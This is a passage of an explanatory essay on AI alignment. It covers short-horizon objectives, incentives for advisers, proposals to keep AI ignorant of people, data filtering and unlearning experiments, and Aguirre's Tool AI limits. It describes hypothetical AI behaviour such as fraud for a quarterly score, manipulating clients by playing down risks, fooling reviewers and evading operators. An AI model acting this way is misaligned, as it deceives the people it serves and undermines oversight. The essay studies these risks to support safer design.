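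Even with a deadline, the system has reason to pursue subgoals that pay off quickly, such as borrowing money and buying as many useful machines as it can early in the quarter. If a more capable system could earn $90 a day with the same machine, it would recover the cost in 10 days and keep buying until day 80. A deadline that rules out most subgoals for a weak system may therefore rule out few for a strong one.

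The deadline also removes some reasons for restraint. Suppose the system can earn $8,000 this quarter by selling a service honestly, or take in $30,000 by selling annual subscriptions to a service it can't provide. The fraud will cost the company $50,000 in refunds and fines next year, for a net loss of $20,000, but it adds $22,000 more to the quarterly score than honest selling would. Agents in business simulations have already ignored refund requests when they saw no penalty for doing so.

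The company could subtract expected refunds and fines from the quarterly score. But someone would then have to predict what customers and regulators will do over the following year, and the system would also benefit from predicting it. Making the objective safer in this way makes a broader world model more useful.

Limits on scope and resources would help more. The company could set a target of $10,000, beyond which profit earns the system no further reward, and give it a fixed budget and a short list of permitted actions. The system might still keep some spare cash to make sure it reaches the target, but it would have little use for a research laboratory. Drexler's reply is persuasive for a task like this one. It applies only partly to a quarterly profit target, which is limited in duration but not in scope.

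Even a separate score for each quarter may not keep a system focused on the short term. If the company tries many versions of the system and keeps the ones with the best results over five years, it will favour versions that prepare for later quarters. Drexler accepts that competition has a similar effect across an economy, pushing companies and technologies towards acquiring resources and improving themselves, even if every individual task is bounded.

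### Ngo and Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will help people most with goals they can measure easily and soon. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and see what works, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever will persuade him. Neither method is enough to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano describes a future in which corporations pursuing profit come to rely on manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

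About two years later, Ngo interpreted this as a warning about narrow systems that aren't agents, and he doubted that such systems could do these things. He asked how anyone could train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion will lead to an arrest months later. He thought the world was so complex and interlinked that taking a measurable objective to an extreme against inventive human opposition would require reasoning roughly as general as a person's. A system that could do it would be a general agent with bad goals, which is a more familiar worry. Ngo also thought that systems this general could learn to follow vague instructions, so people wouldn't have to give them crude targets.

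His main exception was emotional manipulation. Developers can collect a lot of feedback on what moves people, manipulating one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly. Much the same conditions let simple pricing programs do well with almost no knowledge.

Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. The systems he described seemed to optimize for measurable objectives, but he considered this "mostly orthogonal" to whether they were narrow and whether they were agents. Ngo then added a note that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his post, and removed it from another version. Christiano was right to make this distinction, since an agent with a detailed understanding of the world can still have the objective of increasing a bank balance. But Ngo's argument about extortion still gives a reason to expect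 that extreme success at a narrow objective would require broad knowledge.

Christiano and Ngo continued to disagree about what a system trained on short tasks would do over longer periods. Christiano thought that a system able to plan 100 days ahead might extend its plans to 10,000 days in a simple way, by first acquiring money and other flexible forms of influence. Ngo answered that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year. He instead expected systems to carry over a general habit of following instructions. Christiano objected that training would fit equally well with a habit of doing whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly. The two habits lead to different behavior when a system can fool that person.

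Neither of them claimed to have settled this. Christiano gave a close to 50% chance that long-term results would be too expensive to use in training. Simulating a year of vending now costs hundreds of dollars, so developers can measure long-term results fairly cheaply, but only in a simulator.

They also disagreed about Facebook's news feed. Ngo thought that it steers the future towards political polarization in a weak sense, although it isn't an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which doesn't meaningfully steer the world towards more toast. He would call it steering if a feed chose posts for their long-term effect on polarization. A feed can get better at attracting clicks today without getting any better at polarizing people.

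Christiano was more concerned about A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores best. If the company tested on more people for longer, the process would push the future towards whatever the tests measured. So the period a score covers matters here too. Changing users' opinions does little to raise a feed's score if the score counts this minute's clicks, but could raise it a lot if the score measures whether they still visit next year.

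### Advice that works and advice that people accept

Drexler's discussion of AI advisers shows how much can depend on the wording of an objective. If developers optimize an adviser to produce good results, it benefits from getting clients to follow its advice, possibly by manipulating them. Drexler proposes instead optimizing it for the results that would follow if clients took its advice.

| Advice | Gain if followed | Chance the owner follows it | Average gain |
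|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with its risks stated honestly | $1,000 | 40% | $400 |
| Plan A, with its risks played down | $1,000 | 90% | $900 |
| Plan B, with its risks stated honestly | $600 | 80% | $480 |

An adviser scored on average gain does best by recommending plan A and playing down the risks. If it is instead scored on the gain when the owner follows the advice, it should still recommend plan A, but its score is $1,000 however it describes the risks. It therefore has no incentive to learn what the owner fears or which phrases are reassuring, though it still has to know about the shop, its customers and its competitors. Everitt and colleagues' proposal for recommender systems similarly removes the incentive to influence people.

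The drawback of Drexler's wording is that the adviser recommends plan A even though the owner will probably reject it and do nothing. An honest adviser scored on average gain would foresee this and recommend plan B. Drexler suggests that advisers instead present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the client.

To measure the gain, developers would also have to estimate what the plan would do for everyone who received the advice, including those who turned it down. Suppose plan A earns $1,500 for experienced owners and $500 for beginners, and there are equally many of each. If developers look only at the records of owners who followed the advice, an adviser can raise its score from $1,000 to $1,500 by filling the plan's description with jargon that puts beginners off. The adviser would then benefit again from predicting how people will react to a message.

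Competition may not favor the safer wording either. Drexler expected that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers could be those best at appealing to people, even when their advice is harmful. In the example, nine in ten owners accept the version of plan A that plays down the risks, while only four in ten accept the honest version.

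## Can a system be kept ignorant of people and still do useful work?

Changing how an adviser is scored can remove its incentive to manipulate clients but leaves its knowledge of them intact. Some researchers have proposed narrowing the system's world model so that it contains little knowledge of people that could be misused.

*Behaviorist genie*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, which has many pages on AI alignment, describes an AI that understands matter well enough to invent powerful technology but has only limited models of minds. A "genie", in Bostrom's terminology, carries out a series of limited orders. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing people's inner lives.

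In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed building specialist systems that know only their own subject. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued for more research on safe AI without human models. Evan Hubinger (2020) cited their essay in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* to support "STEM AI", which would work only on science, engineering and mathematics.

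| Proposal | What the system lacks | How developers keep it out | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist genie | Detailed models of minds, perhaps including its own | Limit it to approved kinds of model whenever it tries to model a mind | It manipulates its programmers, or simulates people so closely that the simulations can suffer |
| Drexler's specialists | Knowledge outside one specialty | Start with a nearly empty learner and control what it learns | It combines broad knowledge with long-range plans of its own |
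| Kumar and Garrabrant's approach | Information about what people want and approve of | No single method; for example, train in artificial worlds and not on human text and video | It fools reviewers, or a bug turns its knowledge against people |
| STEM AI | Anything outside abstract technical problems | Train only on those problems and inspect the model's internals | It tricks people, or becomes more like an agent by modelling agents |

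### Keeping knowledge out

Drexler's plan has the most detailed method. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can write something down.

1. A capable AI system rewrites itself to be as small as possible while keeping its general ability to learn. Vocabulary, history and other particular facts drop out, because they take up space and are easy to teach later.
2. Developers teach separate copies separate subjects, such as theorem proving or aircraft design, and audit the material.
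3. They shrink each specialist again, which can remove its ability to learn anything more.
4. Each task starts from the same saved copy, so a specialist can't accumulate information from one task to the next.
5. Developers connect the specialists to handle larger jobs.

The approach relies on some things being impossible to work out by intelligence alone. A brilliant learner that has never seen language can't guess a vocabulary, because it has no way to choose between English, Chinese and Klingon. A detailed plan for acting in the world also has to contain facts about it, so a learner without those facts can't have one.

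Drexler acknowledged that it may be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. He also warned that safe specialists could become dangerous in combination. One component of his proposed engineering system talked to users and knew their language and preferences, so the system wasn't wholly ignorant of people. By 2019 he was relying less on keeping systems ignorant, and argued that broad knowledge could be safe in a system with a bounded task.

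A behaviorist genie would need a way to recognize every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people affect, such as road traffic, the price of copper and the contents of most rooms. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the system studies it. But if the system proposed a new subject every second, as in Arbital's example, the monitors would have to make 86,400 decisions a day.

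STEM AI has a different weakness. Even if inspectors confirm that a model thinks only about technical problems, it might solve one by building a second model that thinks about other things. Hubinger was unsure how best to prevent this.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns a city that uses a very capable AI system to design its transit network. The city first runs the system on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting evidence. Should officials now give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes?

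Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether a design that looks good is actually good depends on whether the system models people. Officials want a good transit network, but they can check only whether a design looks good to them. If the system knows about transit and nothing about officials, the easiest way for it to produce a design that looks good is to produce one that is good. A system that also knows what officials notice can produce designs that suit their judgment and hide flaws from them.

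Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose that 80 of every 100 designs are good and that officials approve 90% of the good ones. If the system has no model of humans, officials also approve 20% of the flawed designs. If it has one and aims for approval, the flaws in its designs are mostly ones that officials overlook, so they approve 90% of the flawed designs.

| System | Good designs approved | Flawed designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
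|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 72 | 4 | 95% |
| Human model, aims for approval | 72 | 18 | 80% |

In the first case, approval by the officials raises the chance that a design is good from 80% to 95%. In the second, the chance stays at 80%, so the review doesn't help the city. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied the subject than of those who studied past papers.

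Even a system that knows nothing about people may end up with flaws that officials can't see, if engineers adjust it whenever officials reject a design and stop when officials are satisfied. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people debug the system, whereas a system with a human model can tailor every design to its reviewers.

They also argue that ignorance of people limits the harm from programming errors. A programmer who accidentally swaps a plus sign for a minus sign could make a system seek the opposite of its intended objective. If the objective was to satisfy human preferences, the system would then seek what people most want to avoid. A puzzle-solving system with the same error would probably do less harm. The argument requires only that information about human preferences makes the worst errors worse, not that the system wants to deceive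 anyone.

### Tasks done for people

The transit example also shows the main difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant concede: it's hard even to specify some tasks without giving the system information about people. A transit network must serve the places where people live and work, at the times they travel. Kumar and Garrabrant add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them.

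The city could reduce the problem by distinguishing passengers from reviewers. A table of how many people travel between each pair of districts in each hour would let a system plan routes while revealing little about what transit officials overlook. Such a table is close to a value-equivalent model if the score depends only on those journeys. But it can't predict how many passengers would start driving if fares rose, unless someone adds that information. Each addition like this would make the plan more useful but also give the system more knowledge of people.

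Someone also has to turn "a good transit network" into a specification that doesn't refer to human judgment. A system told to minimize average journey time might cut a slow bus route to a hospital. People often leave out things they care about when they write specifications, and a system that models people could fill in some of the gaps. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that nobody knows how to automate writing specifications without human models, and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

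Purely technical work avoids much of this difficulty. Specialist systems in drug design already find proteins that bind to a target without any information about patients. Hubinger suggested that solving problems like these could bring larger economic benefits than any other use of advanced AI. But STEM AI couldn't help align other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on not modeling people. It might therefore make more advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

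### Does ignorance solve much?

A mirror of the Arbital page credits Paul Christiano with a short comment under the entry. He thought, for two reasons, that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it didn't deserve attention while more urgent problems remained.

Christiano had two doubts about keeping AI ignorant of people. First, it would make AI much less effective, and he would be shocked if developers accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought that would take a very well-coordinated group or world, and the failure of every reasonable alternative. Second, ignorance might not make AI much easier to control. If a system behaves well until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

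Kumar and Garrabrant's point about programming errors partly addresses this. Developers might not know that their system is deeply flawed, and such a system would have more trouble evading its operators if it couldn't predict their mistakes. Ignorance is therefore useful as a second line of defence, but not as evidence that a system is safe. Their point doesn't address Christiano's objection about cost.

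In a discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano doubted that a system could follow orders without understanding the person giving them, since a system told to do no harm has to predict what its user would call harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital's material on AI, replied that a system could make a burrito while avoiding unnecessary effects on its surroundings, and report any large effects it expected so that people could check them. He argued that it wouldn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term consequences of AI-made burritos.

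Christiano replied that a rough human model would be enough to prevent the worst mistakes. For example, even a rough model can predict that users won't knowingly give an order that kills them. He added that a system that can't predict its users' decisions must keep asking them, which would become impractical as the number of decisions grew. Neither convinced the other, but the exchange suggests that a system may need far less knowledge of people to avoid obvious disasters than to work for long without supervision.

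### Garrabrant and Shah

By 2021 Garrabrant had a better argument, which he made in a debate with Rohin Shah (Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). He thought that, with enough research, inspectors might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system is thinking about people in order to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

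Shah agreed that this made oversight harder, but was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people supply the training feedback. He partly changed his mind when Garrabrant argued that human oversight can bring in information about people even if the task doesn't. Shah restated this as a difference between feedback on results and feedback on reasoning. Comments on a physics system's reasoning give it information about the people who write them, even if its answers have nothing to do with people. Using made-up numbers to illustrate the difference, Shah said such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold in a physics system, but by only 1% in a sales or marketing system.

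Developers therefore face a trade-off. If they judge only a system's results, it may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands, but judging its reasoning as well teaches it about its judges. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was larger and wanted researchers to explore both approaches.

Shah thought that a physics system somewhat smarter than people would probably be safe, because it would need to understand people to deceive them. He was more worried about a vastly smarter one. If it had its own goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people in its way, and it could learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that keeping a system ignorant of people wasn't a permanent solution, but he hoped such a system might produce one decisive technology, like a reliable brain scanner.

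An audience member also objected that a system might know nothing about humans and still reason about agents in general, which could be enough for it to attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant found such reasoning worrying, though less so than detailed models of humans, and wasn't sure a very powerful system could do without it.

Neither Shah nor Garrabrant thought the plan to keep AI ignorant of people was likely to succeed. Shah considered approaches based on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work, while Garrabrant wanted the plan explored because no existing one satisfied him. Shah did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This is much easier than enforcing ignorance, since it only requires choosing tasks that give a system less reason to model people.

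### When the knowledge comes first

Shah also said that learning from people how to reason would probably be the best approach in most cases, because it would be much easier than discovering how to reason from scratch. Developers of general-purpose models have taken this approach, training them on human writing rather than in the artificial worlds that Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested. The models therefore learn about people before they get a task.

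Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, traced when some of this knowledge appears. They gave false-belief tests, in which a character doesn't know that something has changed, to two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, at several stages of training. For example, if Ben moves Anna's keys while she is out, a reader who follows her beliefs expects her to look where she left them. Only models that were large enough and had trained on enough text did better than chance, and the ability appeared fairly late in pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training on examples and preferences improved it further.

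The ability was fragile. Wording such as "Anna thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to her even when her belief was true. So pretraining can produce a partial and unreliable model of people before anyone gives the system a specific task, such as running a business or designing a protein.

In practice, then, it matters whether the objective rewards the system for using what it knows about people. When a laboratory measures whether a protein binds to its target, knowledge of the staff can't improve the score unless the system can influence the measurement. If managers instead score the same model on its written report about the protein, knowing what impresses them is an advantage.

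In the transit example, the city could score designs on journey times in a simulator built by an independent team. Knowing what officials like wouldn't improve the score, so reviews would be more informative, for the reason Kumar and Garrabrant gave. The system could still exploit errors in the simulator. Earlier training may also matter, because developers commonly use human ratings to train general-purpose models. Such a model may have had a lot of practice at producing answers that people approve of before it works on transit.

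This also affects how developers can argue that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "knowledge-limited" as one of the claims they can make, with the example of a system that can't retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base. As with the stock-ordering software, that claim is much more plausible for a small program than for a general-purpose model.

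### What filtering has removed so far

Developers can try to remove knowledge from the training text before a model learns it, or from the model afterwards. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that filtering the text can work well for a specialized subject.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a test case to compare filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) out of training data with discarding whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to other abilities. In the largest models tested, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing power used in training by a factor of about 7,000.

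*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered training data to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more specialized material. One of their filters removed about 5% of the documents from the second stage, and they replaced these with other scientific text. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training. But the models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for example by a search tool, so filtering is weaker protection for an agent that can browse the internet.

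Filtering was less successful in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested whether models behave better if their training text contains less discussion of AI. Filtering brought only marginal gains over adding text with positive examples of AI behaviour. The researchers judged these gains too small to justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of losing useful data.

Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, is less reliable. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) reports that many methods mask knowledge instead of removing it. In a test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, retraining a model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost restored most of its accuracy on the others. A model can also rebuild an ability from the knowledge that remains, according to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), and removing one kind of knowledge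 can affect others in ways that are hard to predict.

No published experiment seems to have removed knowledge of human behaviour in general. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a related proposal to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" and compare how well they reason about minds. The proposal is meant to find out how models learn this, not to make them safer. Filtering out these words would probably leave a lot of information about minds in the text, since a story in which Anna searches the wrong drawer teaches something about beliefs without using either word.

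Human behaviour is also much harder to separate from everything else than medicine is. It is the subject of novels, news, court judgments and product reviews, and traces of it appear in software manuals and recipes. Removing all of it would leave little text, and a model trained on what remained might not understand an ordinary request. This would complicate the vending experiment that compares a normal model with one stripped of its knowledge of people, because the stripped model might fail for reasons unrelated to business.

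A narrower filter could remove guides to fraud, interrogation and evading auditors but leave ordinary social knowledge in place. This would do less damage to the system's usefulness, but it might also be less effective. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that filtering may work better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Manipulation may be closer to the second kind. Someone who has never read a guide to fraud can still work out that a frightened customer is easier to rush, and a model might infer the same from novels.

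### Limiting a combination of properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would let AI systems know about people but restrict how developers combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre considers systems dangerous when they have high levels of all three, and argues that society should build "Tool AI" that avoids this combination.

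| System | Aguirre's concern | Kumar and Garrabrant's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant general assistant that acts only when asked | Lower, because it has little autonomy | High, because it models its users |
| Superhuman chess program that plays unattended | Lower, because it isn't general | Low |
| Brilliant physics system that runs its own projects but knows nothing about people | Depends on how general it is | Lower |
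| Brilliant general agent that runs a company | High | High |

The difference is clearest with the assistant. Aguirre's approach would let it keep its knowledge of people, and so most of its usefulness, as long as people stayed in control of what it did. But limiting its autonomy wouldn't restore the value of a review, because an assistant trained to win approval could still play down a plan's risks.

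Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and protection from that liability for more limited systems. Enforcing these rules wouldn't require anyone to inspect what a model represents internally. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than a model's knowledge of people, though computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

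Developers have a strong incentive to add the missing property. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that existing systems might be capable but narrow, general but dependent on constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. By 2026, general-purpose models were running simulated businesses for a year at a time, which required considerable autonomy as well as broad knowledge. Aguirre would also allow companies to combine AI tools into larger systems if people kept control of the whole. Drexler's warning about combining specialists applies here, because a company could connect several permitted tools and create a system with all three properties.
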